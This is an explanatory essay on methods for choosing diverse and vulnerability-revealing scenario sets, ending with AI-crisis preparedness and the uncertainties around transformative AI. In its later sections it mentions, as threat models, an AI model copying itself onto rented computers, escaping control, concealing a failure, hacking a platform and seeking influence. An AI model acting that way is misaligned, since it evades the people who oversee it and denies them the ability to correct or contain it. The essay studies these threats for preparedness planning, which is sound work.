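The planners choose the weight *w*, between 0 and 1. They also decide how much each axis counts, which can matter more than *w*. If the company thought a difference in cars mattered only a tenth as much as the same difference in panels, Old Island and Cars Only would be almost the same future. The rule would then keep only one of them and replace the other with Half and Half.

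People who disagree about which differences matter will therefore disagree about which set is most diverse. *Choosing diverse sets of plausible scenarios in multidimensional exploratory futures techniques* (Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort, 2015) presents a method for finding a small set that stays diverse under different views of the factors and of what counts as a difference. The method starts from the combinations left after a morphological analysis. CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, and its partners used the method's software for regional scenarios about food security, livelihoods and environmental change.

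Researchers can also measure the diversity of existing scenario sets. Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg, in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, found that the storylines behind the IPCC's emissions scenarios were not as diverse as they could have been. Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*, found that six major global sets did relatively well, but that covering more of the possible futures may mean adding redundant scenarios. On the island, for example, the best fourth scenario is Half and Half, which covers the empty middle of the square but lowers the smallest distance between any two scenarios from 1 to 0.71.

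A diverse set can leave a large gap in the middle, because the points farthest from one another are usually at the edges. *Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) uses a computer to look for sets that are comprehensive and plausible as well as diverse.

### Polyscene

A point on a square shows where a future ends but not how the world gets there. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes software that also generates the sequence of events. Two scenarios count as different if they end with different values of the main uncertainties, and the software produces one story for every ending it can reach.

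An analyst first describes the actors, what each one wants, and the events that can happen, along with the conditions each event requires and the effects it has. The analyst also sets a maximum number of events per story. The software then looks for a story that contains no contradiction, changes something the organisation cares about, and ends differently from what the organisation expects. The story's events must also be causally connected, and each actor must have a reason for what it does. After finding a story, the software rules out that ending and searches for another, until it can reach no new ones. In practice, a logic solver does all this in a single run.

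Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a simplified version of the 1973 oil shock. The two uncertainties are whether the oil producers stay united and whether war breaks out in the Middle East. When limited to three events per story, the software finds two stories. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the producers impose an embargo. In the other, the producers fall out and the importing economy grows. The software excludes peace with united producers because that was the expected future. It also excludes war with divided producers because that story takes four events.

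In a larger trial, the software started from relations between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States on 1 January 2021. It drew these largely from a database of world news. The six countries form 15 pairs, each of which can end at war or at peace, so there are 32,768 possible endings. With a limit of five events, the software reached eight of them. Five pairs were at war in at least one story. Three of those pairs had gone to war by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. The other two pairs (Iran and Ukraine, and Russia and the United States) had not, and neither had any of the ten pairs that the software left at peace in every story.

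Someone who picked five pairs at random would include all three real wars only about 2 percent of the time. But random choice is a weak baseline, because three of the five pairs were already hostile in the starting data, and a hostile pair needs fewer events to reach war. The researchers also wrote the rules after the wars had happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not a separate test. Some of the stories are also odd. In the one that ends in war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for support, although the starting data list Ukraine and Iran as hostile to each other. Planners looking for early signs of that war would learn little from this story, even though its ending was right.

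The event budget also limits what the software can find. The Russia–Ukraine war overlapped with the fighting between Iran and the United States in June 2025, but no story of five events contained both wars. Raising the budget to seven events brought the number of endings to eleven, including one with both wars.

A second trial modelled a European manufacturer that gets its parts through the Suez Canal. The software found three endings: the canal closed, ships diverted, or both. These included the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but not what happened a month later, when Tesla, Volvo Cars and others halted production in Europe for lack of parts. In the model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, and those six events already exceed the limit of five. Raising the limit to seven still produced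 only three endings.

Polyscene measures spread more crudely than the distance rule because it checks only whether two endings differ, not by how much. As a result, four of the eight conflict stories include a war between Iran and the United States. It also has no fixed limit on the number of scenarios, so an analyst with many uncertainties and a large budget could end up with too many to read. But everyone can check whether two endings differ without agreeing on weights, which is an advantage over the distance rule.

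### Robust decision making and scenario discovery

Unlike these measures of spread, robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers developed, starts with a plan. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes the method's aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. Analysts test a plan in a computer model under hundreds or thousands of futures and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the plan, or add a backup that takes effect when a warning sign appears, and test it again.

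Scenario discovery is the search for what the failures have in common. Suppose the island's company plans to keep its diesel station and continue billing for each unit of electricity. If few households have panels, sales will cover the cost of the station. If nearly all have them, the company can close the station and rent out batteries. If half have them, it will still need the station for cloudy weeks but may sell too little electricity to pay for it, unless many people charge cars at night.

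Uncertain Futures, an online guide, divides scenario discovery into three steps. The first is to build a database of model runs. The company's analysts run their model 1,000 times with different figures for panels, cars and the price of diesel. They must also choose a threshold for failure, such as a loss of more than €2 million a year. With that threshold, the plan fails in 200 runs.

Next, an algorithm searches for a "box", a set of ranges, one for each of a few conditions, that together contain many of the failures. A common choice is the patient rule induction method, or PRIM. It starts with a box that contains every run, then tries cutting a thin slice from either end of each range, such as the tenth of the runs with the cheapest diesel. It makes the cut that most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs, then repeats. Another algorithm, CART, repeatedly splits the runs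 to form a decision tree.

Finally, analysts judge the boxes by two measures. TMIP-EMAT, a software toolkit, defines coverage as the share of all the cases of interest that are in the box. Density is the share of the runs in the box that are cases of interest. When the cases of interest are failures:

coverage = failures in the box ÷ all failures

density = failures in the box ÷ all runs in the box

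| Conditions | Runs in the box | Failures in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Panels on 30–70% of homes, cars at fewer than 60% | 240 | 160 | 80% | 67% |
| The same, with diesel above €1.50 a litre | 120 | 108 | 54% | 90% |

Adding the diesel price as a condition raises the share of failures in the box but leaves nearly half of all failures outside it. The company might use the two-condition box to decide what to monitor, because it contains most of the failures. For a story about a future in which the plan fails, it might add expensive diesel as a third condition. Analysts also prefer boxes with few conditions, because people can understand and remember them.

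The analysts spread their runs evenly over each range without considering which values were more likely, so a density of 67 percent does not mean that the plan has a 67 percent chance of failing under those conditions.

### Scenario discovery in practice

Bryant and Lempert (2010), in *Thinking inside the box*, applied the method to renewable energy policy in the United States. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the search on their data, which contain 882 runs and 89 cases of interest, so the density before any cuts is about 10 percent. The first box the algorithm returns contains 45 runs, all of them cases of interest, which gives a density of 100 percent and a coverage of 51 percent. But the box misses the other 44 cases and has conditions on six factors, which is a lot to fit into one scenario, so analysts would probably accept a lower density in return for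 a simpler and larger box.

Some of the conditions in a box may also be there by chance. Analysts can test for this by repeating the search on random parts of the data and counting how often each condition reappears. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) reports such a test for a set of energy factors. When the repeated boxes matched the original's coverage, a condition on the backstop price of biomass reappeared 70 percent of the time, and one on shifts in oil supply 50 percent. When they matched its density, the two conditions reappeared 100 and 80 percent of the time. A writer could reasonably build a story around the biomass price but would have weaker grounds for building one around oil supply.

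According to the same presentation, PRIM tends to overfit and can settle on a box that is better than its neighbours but not the best available. One remedy is to run the search separately on different subsets of the factors, combine the results and discard boxes with conditions that could easily be due to chance.

Water managers have used scenario discovery for a much larger decision. The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in seven American states, and in 2012 the US Bureau of Reclamation completed a study of its future up to 2060. Analysts tested the existing management of the river in 23,508 futures, which combined different river flows, levels of demand and operating rules. One aim was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, a large reservoir, above 1,000 feet. This management was vulnerable when the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and there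 was also an eight-year drought that averaged less than 13 million. Such conditions had occurred before.

These two conditions make a useful scenario because managers can compare them with measurements of the river. The analysts then tested packages of measures such as conservation, water reuse and desalination, adding each measure only when lake levels or flows fell below set thresholds. In futures with a declining water supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5–7.5 billion a year. A package with a more environmental focus cost $4.75–5.25 billion but protected the lake less well. In many futures none of the packages was enough, so the managers needed options not yet on their list.

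### The Parker study

A clear box is useful only if people can work with it. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments and interviews with decision-makers about scenarios produced by computer and by conventional methods.

The experiments dealt with failures that lie in a diagonal band, as they often do, which a box with sides parallel to the axes fits badly. For example, the island's company might lose money whenever panels on houses and panels on hotels add up to a certain amount, however they are divided. Analysts can fix this by rotating the axes, which means combining several factors into a new one. Participants preferred rotated boxes for their greater accuracy and simplicity, but mainly when the combined factors were similar in kind. The total number of panels is easier to understand than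 a mixture of panels and the price of diesel.

In the interviews, experts found the conventional scenarios easier to understand and most useful for deciding what a study should cover. They thought the computer-derived ones contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and choosing between options. This suggests using conventional scenarios early in a project and scenario discovery later. However, the study measured what people preferred and found useful, which may not match what improves their decisions. Lempert, who co-wrote the study, also helped develop scenario discovery.

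### When spread and vulnerability disagree

For the electricity company, the largest-minimum-distance rule gave Old Island, All Electric and Cars Only. The company's plan survives in all three, but the rule left out Half and Half, in the middle of the square, where the plan fails. The ski resort had the same problem when it tested a plan only at the two ends of an axis. Scenario discovery would find the failure, because Half and Half lies inside the box.

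But planners who choose scenarios only by vulnerability can make the opposite mistake. Suppose the company replaces its charge per unit with a fixed monthly fee. It can now pay for the station in Half and Half, but the new plan fails in All Electric and Nearly All, because households with both panels and a car battery can avoid the fee by disconnecting from the grid. The company would find this problem if it tested the new plan in the three corners, but the plan would seem safe if the company had kept only scenarios from the box where its old plan failed.

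Eker and Kwakkel give this as a reason not to select scenarios by the weaknesses of a single policy. Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues had combined the two approaches in an optimisation method, and Eker and Kwakkel use a version with two steps. They first keep only the futures in which every outcome is in the worse half of its range, across many randomly chosen policies. They then try every possible small set of the remaining futures and pick the most diverse. The second step takes a lot of computing, since even 100 futures make about 3.9 million sets of four.

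Eker and Kwakkel tested the procedure on a standard made-up problem, in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake. Searching for good policies in the selected futures produced a wider range of trade-offs and more robust policies than searching in a single reference future. A drawback of the filter is that it would reject a future in which the town's economy booms while the lake dies, because one of the outcomes is good. They do not recommend their cut-off as a general rule, and planners who care about such futures should filter on each outcome separately.

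The island's planners can do this without a computer. They could reserve one place for Half and Half, where the present plan fails, and choose the other two scenarios to make the set as spread out as possible. Three sets tie on the smallest distance between scenarios, and of these, the one that adds Old Island and All Electric has the largest average distance. This gives the planners a low, a middle and a high scenario, but the company loses money in the middle one, so managers are less likely to treat it as the safe choice.

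### What the model leaves out

Neither approach can find an uncertainty that nobody put into the model. If the island might one day get a cable from the mainland but the model doesn't include one, no number of runs will show the company what cheap imported power would do to its plan. Polyscene had this problem with the Panama Canal. The software correctly included an ending in which ships were diverted, but in that ending a blockage sent them around South America. In reality, a drought reduced traffic, and the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by rail, an option the model did not contain.

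The ranges analysts test impose a similar limit. If they vary the price of diesel only between €1 and €2, they won't discover that a plan fails at €3. Analysts also choose what counts as failure, and a company that counted blackouts instead of losses might find quite different boxes. Uncertain Futures notes that analysts have run scenario discovery separately for several measures of performance, which at least shows how much the choice matters.

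Planners can reduce these problems by letting critics of the plan choose some of the inputs, or by using a second model built on different assumptions. People in a workshop are also better than a model at suggesting that someone might lay a cable, while computers are better at finding combinations of known conditions that nobody would have thought of.

### Planning for AI crises without a model

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) apply the principles of robust decision making to AI crises, for which they have no such model. They ask what a government would need to be able to do whichever crisis occurred. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, someone would have to detect it, and some agency would need the legal power to shut it down.

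They choose their scenarios by spread. An American set of 15 national planning scenarios included 12 about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. To avoid a similar bias, Mengesha and colleagues take four classes of threat and fix three yes-or-no questions for each:

| Class of threat | Questions that distinguish its scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is access to the AI concentrated? Is the harm tangible? Has the AI improved itself repeatedly? |
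| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the user authorised? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does someone intend the outcome? Is the user authorised? Is access concentrated? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does someone intend the outcome? Is access concentrated? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three such questions have eight combinations of answers, so four classes would give 32 scenarios, but the library contains 28. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team preferred the more severe ones.

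The researchers then judge for themselves how each plan performs, whereas in robust decision making a model would calculate this. They list 65 capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as containing the deployment of a model. For each scenario, they ask whether the capability is relevant, whether a competent government could use it without preparing in advance, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. A government can choose among several decision rules, such as counting only capabilities that would change the course of the crisis, instead of using a single threshold for failure.

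So far the team has rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If that result held up, governments could start on both without first agreeing on their attitude to risk. But when only decisive capabilities counted, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing deployment qualified in 32 percent, the highest share of all. All but one of the 13 capabilities would usually need preparation before a crisis. In some scenarios about loss of control, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a government with most of them might still fail.

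The researchers rightly say that their specific ranking is tentative. Nobody has seen a government contain an escaped AI, so ratings of how well this would work are informed guesses. A model would also contain guesses, but analysts could vary them thousands of times and see which ones affected the results. Mengesha and colleagues recommend asking a larger panel of experts, who would give their reasons before their scores. They also tried using language models to do the rating, but say this method should first be checked against experts.

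The researchers acknowledge another problem with giving every scenario the same weight, which is that the mix of scenarios in the library implicitly weights the scores. A capability that is useful in 7 of the 28 scenarios scores 25 percent. If the team added a fifth class of eight scenarios in which it was useless, its score would fall to 19 percent, although it would be just as useful in the original seven. The team also compared its library with the British government's five scenarios for 2030. Each crisis could happen in at least two of those worlds, but most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn. A government that expected slow progress might therefore give some of the crises less weight.

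The yes-or-no questions also leave out intermediate cases. A user is either authorised or not, but in a real crisis a ministry might be using a powerful model under a law that the courts had not yet interpreted. Officials could lose days arguing over who had the right to intervene, which might not happen if the use were clearly legal or illegal. Adding one intermediate case to each class would require only 52 more judgements for the 13 capabilities, on top of the 364 needed to rate each capability once in every existing scenario.

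## Which uncertainties to span for transformative AI

Mengesha and colleagues could ask different questions about each kind of crisis, but planners who want scenarios about the whole course of transformative AI need one list of uncertainties. Six candidates come up repeatedly: when transformative AI arrives, how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it (takeoff), how hard it is to make AI act as intended, which technical approach produces transformative AI, how concentrated control of AI is, and how much states cooperate.

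### Katzke's proposal

Katzke argued for planning with such a list in a post for Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk from AI, which includes human extinction and futures in which people permanently lose control of what happens to them. Katzke calls the items "strategic parameters", Matthijs Maas's term for features of the world that determine which ways of governing AI would work. Some are facts that nobody can change, and others are policies. One actor may be able to change a parameter that another cannot.

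With only two parameters, planners can reason through every combination. Katzke combines three dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across cognitive tasks), taken from the economist Anton Korinek, with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, taken from the AI company Anthropic. Which date is better may depend on how hard safety is. We might prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five if we considered the dates alone, but if safety turns out to be easy, the earlier date might be better because the benefits would come sooner. Hua and Belfield, who studied whether the EU could still enforce its competition law as AI developed, had 486 combinations and so examined most parameters one at a time, which can't show how the effect of one parameter depends on another.

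Katzke would judge a strategy against "threat models", descriptions of how a catastrophe could happen, and "theories of victory", descriptions of how people could avert one. Theories of victory may be more useful, because it is easier to design a strategy to reach one outcome than to avoid many. They should also keep reducing the risk over time, because a steady 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year adds up to about 63 percent over a century.

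In April 2024 Convergence Analysis published AI Clarity, a research agenda for collecting and generating scenarios and testing strategies against them. AI Clarity gives special attention to futures in which transformative AI arrives within ten years, since society would have little time to prepare. That priority is reasonable, but it fits awkwardly with the stated aim of finding strategies that reduce risk across all plausible scenarios. For example, an emergency law designed for 2028 might have lost public support by 2045. AI Clarity also warns that detailed scenarios could show developers faster routes to dangerous AI, and proposes publishing general insights instead of technical details.

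### When transformative AI arrives

A timing axis could run from transformative AI arriving by 2028 to its arriving after 2045. At the end of 2026, well-informed people still disagree about the date by more than a decade. Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

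Two weeks earlier, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) had predicted that AI would match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Erdil and Kokotajlo could still both support a precaution that is worth taking if the chance of an explosion before 2029 is above 5 percent, but only Kokotajlo would support one that required a 35 percent chance. They agreed that society needs a workable plan in either case.

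Timing matters most to people whose projects take years to produce results. A foundation that expects transformative AI in 2028 should pay experienced engineers to move into safety research now, while one that expects it in 2045 could fund doctorates.

### How fast takeoff is

The fast end of this axis is what Erdil calls a software-only singularity. In this scenario, AI improves AI research without needing more chips, the improved AI does the same, and perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. At the slow end, takeoff lasts many years because better AI needs more chips, experiments and money.

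AI can speed up research in both cases. Suppose each generation of AI doubles the speed of research and the first takes 12 months to build. If each new generation requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months, the third takes less than 7, and ten generations take under four years. If each requires three times as much work, the second takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and ten generations take more than a century. (These figures are illustrative.)

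The evidence from AI companies is mixed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. But Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

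Both findings could be correct, because METR measured how much faster the work is going, while Garicano and Imas estimated how quickly it is getting harder. Takeoff speed depends on which effect is larger, so it is still uncertain. It matters most to organisations that have to react to new systems, such as a regulator whose reviews take nine months.

### How hard it is to make AI act as intended

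One uncertainty to span is how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. The easiest and hardest of Anthropic's three levels of difficulty supply the endpoints. In the optimistic scenarios, safety techniques work and tests confirm that the resulting systems are safe. In the pessimistic scenarios, the techniques fail, and testing is mainly useful for convincing other people that the problem can't be solved.

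Current AI systems mostly seem "pretty nice", in Patel's words, but Patel's guests disagreed about how much we can infer from this about future systems that greatly outnumber and outthink people. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, no longer thinks alignment (making AI act as intended) will come automatically as models grow, according to a report listed in Shapira's *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?*. Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* lists a forensic report on how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Such evidence counts against the idea that alignment needs no special effort, but doesn't show whether a large effort would be enough.

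Planners should separate how hard it is to make AI safe from how much effort people put into it. If an axis runs from "safe AI" to "unsafe AI", the unsafe end could mean that nobody knows how to control the system or that the company skipped its tests. A government would respond to the first by funding research or stopping development, and to the second by sending inspectors. Difficulty matters most to developers and to the people who fund safety research.

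### Which technical approach gets there

The endpoints here are different methods of reaching transformative AI. Developers might get there by extending today's language models, which they increasingly train on tasks with answers that a computer can check. Or they might need a new method that allows continual learning, where AI keeps learning from experience as a person does in a job. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), reports that gains from training on checkable answers appear to generalise less well than gains from earlier training on vast amounts of text. It leaves open whether developers will solve continual learning.

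In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) doubted that the current approach of teaching models skills such as using a web browser or Excel made sense if companies were close to building a human-like learner, which could learn those skills for itself. Eleven months later, Patel thought the approach might be enough to automate AI research. AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 88 hours, and AI research also contains many well-defined problems with testable solutions.

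If Patel is right, AI built with today's approach could discover the approach that replaces it. The two endpoints would then be successive stages of one future, so they would make a poor axis for most planners. They still matter to lawmakers who identify dangerous models by the amount of computing used in training, since a dangerous model that learns more efficiently could fall below the threshold.

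### How concentrated control is

Control of transformative AI could rest with one company or government, or with dozens of developers whose models anyone can download. Hobbs and colleagues describe capital, computing power and talent as concentrated in a few frontier companies. But a lead may not last. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trained an AI researcher better than any human in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Shapira links to an Anthropic article on the spread of advanced cyber capabilities, which concerns a downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

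The axis therefore needs a precise definition, because the most advanced AI could be highly concentrated while last year's best abilities are available everywhere. A competition authority needs to know who is ahead today, while a hospital defending itself against hackers needs to know how soon everyone else will have the leader's abilities. The hospital's axis could run from a delay of a few weeks to one of several years.

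### How far states cooperate

At one end, the United States and China accept common limits on AI and let inspectors verify them; at the other, each tries to win a race. A race looks closer to current events. Shapira also links to a report that China rejected a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. The United States is still debating chip exports. Thompson's *The five most important debates in AI right now* presents the arguments that selling advanced chips to China strengthens its military and surveillance, and that refusing to sell them costs American companies revenue and may weaken American leadership in the long run.

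Cooperation is still possible, partly because a shared danger could change what each side wants. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race using game theory and finds that accumulating risks from misuse, misalignment and the spread of AI could create conditions for cooperation.

Cooperation between states depends partly on how hard alignment is. A visible accident might bring states together, while a failure that an AI concealed would give them no reason to act. Planners can still combine the two uncertainties, but they should explain what governments know in each scenario. The resulting scenarios matter to a chipmaker deciding where to build factories and to a small country deciding whether to train inspectors for a treaty that may never exist.

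### Different axes for a government and a developer

Suppose a government and the leading AI developer in its country start from these six candidates. The government must decide which new body to set up this year, and the developer must decide how much of its research to hand over to AI agents.

The government and the developer each begin by setting aside the factors they control. The government can use licences and competition law to strongly influence how concentrated control of AI is at home. The developer chooses its technical approach and influences takeoff speed by deciding how much research to hand over to AI.

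Each then asks which of the remaining uncertainties would change its decision. The government will set up a new body this year whatever the arrival date, and none of its options depends on the technical approach. It would also want similar powers whether a model escaped by itself or a criminal stole it, so it leaves alignment difficulty for the stories. It chooses takeoff speed and foreign cooperation as its axes, because each corner calls for a different body:

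| | Other powers accept common limits | Other powers refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff lasts years | A licensing office that shares inspectors with other countries | A national licensing office |
| Takeoff lasts months | A team that can halt a training run within days | A team that protects hospitals and power grids from foreign AI |

The developer can't choose how hard alignment is, or how close its rivals are. Both would affect how much research it should hand over:

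| | Rivals are weeks behind | Rivals are two years behind |
|---|---|---|
| Present safety methods keep working | Hand over most research, with staff checking the results | Hand it over gradually and use the lead for longer tests |
| Present safety methods fail | Stop, and give the government evidence for restricting everyone | Stop, and use the lead to look for better methods |

A government can use takeoff speed as an axis of its scenario matrix, but an AI developer partly chooses that speed. The government, in turn, partly chooses the distance between competitors, which the developer can use as an axis. If either copied the other's matrix, it would treat some of its own decisions as uncertainties.

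The division isn't perfect. The developer can decide how many AI agents to use but not how quickly AI research gets harder, so the resulting speed is still partly uncertain. The two organisations would also benefit from comparing matrices, because a licensing law that kept small companies out of the market could move the developer from the left column of its matrix to the right.

### Expert surveys and maps of routes

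Planners can also start with a much longer list and use experts' answers to narrow it. Kilian and colleagues did this in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control*. According to Katzke's summary, they defined 14 parameters with 47 possible values in total, which make 15,116,544 combinations. Besides versions of the six candidates, the parameters included the region that leads in AI and how well companies coordinate on safety standards.

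Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts from the public and private sectors, then used morphological analysis to find four scenarios that best captured clusters of answers. They named these Balancing Act, Accelerating Change, Shadow Intelligent Networks and Emergence. The experts were less certain about a future with one powerful AI agent than about a future with many interacting systems, and they were particularly worried about alignment failures and AI that seeks influence.

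Katzke points out that these scenarios predict the future only as well as the experts do. They may also fail to span the possibilities, because clusters form where many experts agree. A future that few experts expect is unlikely to become a scenario, even if it would ruin the plan. The four scenarios are more useful as a record of what experts expected, and planners can add a future that most of those experts rejected.

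Instead of generating combinations, Clarke and colleagues drew a causal map that links 26 parameters to the chance of an existential catastrophe, either directly or through other parameters. Analysts can represent a policy as a change to one parameter and trace its effects. Katzke considers this approach fragile because a simple causal diagram is unlikely to capture something so complex and unprecedented.

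Gruetzemacher and David Paradice had proposed another kind of map in 2019. Their scenario mapping would show possible routes to human-like AI as a network, with arrows from each development to those it makes possible. If several routes shared a development, such as AI that remembers what it learned last week, it would be worth watching whichever of them succeeded. Such a map suits technical steps better than government decisions, which can be reversed.

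### What recent scenario sets vary

Official bodies and research groups published several scenario sets in 2025 and 2026, including the OECD's. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) covers jobs in 2030. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, presents eight scenarios about power between countries. A summary on geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of them. In Cold War 2, decentralised AGI development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In The New '90s, centralised development strengthens the United States. In The Corked Bottle, a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development.

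The last column of the table suggests a decision that each set would suit.

| Set | Scenarios | What differs between them | Suitable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (Hobbs and colleagues) | 4 | Pace of AI progress to 2030 | How soon schools and employers must adapt |
| RAND (Pavel and colleagues) | 8 | How centralised AGI development is and which countries gain | Defence and foreign policy |
| World Economic Forum | 4 | AI advances and talent trends to 2030 | What skills a company should hire or teach |
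| Government Office for Science | 5 | Capability, access, security, adoption, job displacement and cooperation | Whether British policies would work in 2030 |
| Centre for Future Generations | 5, with two endings each | Nine factors, including automated research, alignment and a safety agreement | Which international agreements to seek |

The OECD, World Economic Forum and British scenario sets all describe a single year, 2030, so they merge two candidate uncertainties: when transformative AI arrives and how suddenly. In the OECD's Progress Slows scenario, AI in 2030 can do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. Transformative AI might then arrive suddenly in 2034 or develop gradually over the next twenty years. A ministry would need different plans for each, but a set that ends in 2030 can't distinguish them.

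The OECD's four scenarios also distinguish well between kinds of AI, because each has two variants with different strengths. In Forgetful AI, for example, progress continues but memory lags behind, while in Digital-Only AI physical ability lags. An employer could find these differences more useful than another estimate of how fast AI will progress overall, because a system with poor memory could threaten different jobs from one that can't do physical work.

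The lowest scenario, Progress Stalls, is already out of date. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and imagined progress largely halting after that year, but AI advanced rapidly in 2026, as its results in mathematics show. Progress could still stall in 2027, but planners would have to start that scenario from a much higher level of ability.

The OECD assigns no probabilities, and the experts it consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace of progress. The RAND scenarios vary who gains power, which the OECD's four main scenarios don't. A foreign ministry could combine the two sets by asking how RAND's Cold War 2 scenario would differ if AI progressed slowly or quickly.

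### One detailed trajectory

Some people prefer one carefully worked-out scenario to a set. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows the automation of AI research almost month by month and splits only near the end, into a race and a slowdown. Writing in this much detail forces authors to work out what each government and company would know at each point, which a short description of one corner of a scenario matrix can leave vague.

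A dated story also makes exact projections that are easy to compare with events. Lifland and colleagues, several of whom wrote *AI 2027*, calculated in November 2026 that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which put it five months ahead of the story. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and reached the opposite conclusion, because the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80 percent success had grown much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* projected. The two analyses measured different things, the first a company's overall pace and the second the length of messy everyday tasks.

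The forecasters' own dates have moved back and forth. An "automated coder" is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the date to mid-2028 in April, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made little change in August. By November, all the forecasters on the team expected a later milestone, AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress.

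Anyone who had planned around a single date would have had to revise the plan at least twice that year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence will not arrive in 2027, or if it assumes superintelligence will arrive then and has no fallback. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from the Canadian think tank CIGI, similarly concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of developments, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

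A single trajectory is therefore a good way to find out how events might connect, but a poor test of a plan. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later work by the same authors, sets out the international agreement they would like to see. Together, the two works come close to a small scenario set with cooperation as its main axis.

### Forecasts instead of scenarios

Advocates of probability forecasts can argue that scenarios only postpone the question of likelihood, because if a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others, someone has to judge which group is more likely. Katzke accepts this and recommends using scenarios partly to identify the right questions to forecast.

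Forecasters have struggled with questions about AI. An analysis of a 2019 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus found that the predictions only narrowly beat chance, although a study of other AI questions was more favorable to the site. In a later tournament on existential risks, experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) debated for months, but their estimates of AI risk did not converge.

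Even specialists who update their forecasts often can be badly surprised. In August 2026, the most aggressive forecast from the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November, but METR's report implied that it was. METR's estimate has a wide margin of error, so the forecast may have been less wrong than it looks. The AI Futures Project acknowledged the miss publicly within days of the report and revised its dates, which is much harder to do with scenarios without probabilities.

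Forecasts are most useful when evidence arrives regularly, as it does for the pace of AI research. They help less with whether China and the United States would keep a treaty they haven't yet written, or whether today's safety methods will work on much more capable systems. Planners could forecast the pace of research and write scenarios about the treaty and the safety methods.

### AI as an ordinary technology

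In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. After a capable system is invented, companies must build products with it, and organisations must then change how they work, which is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control during this process, and favour making society more resilient over drastic measures designed for superintelligence. Restricting AI to a few trusted companies, for example, could concentrate power and create single points of failure.

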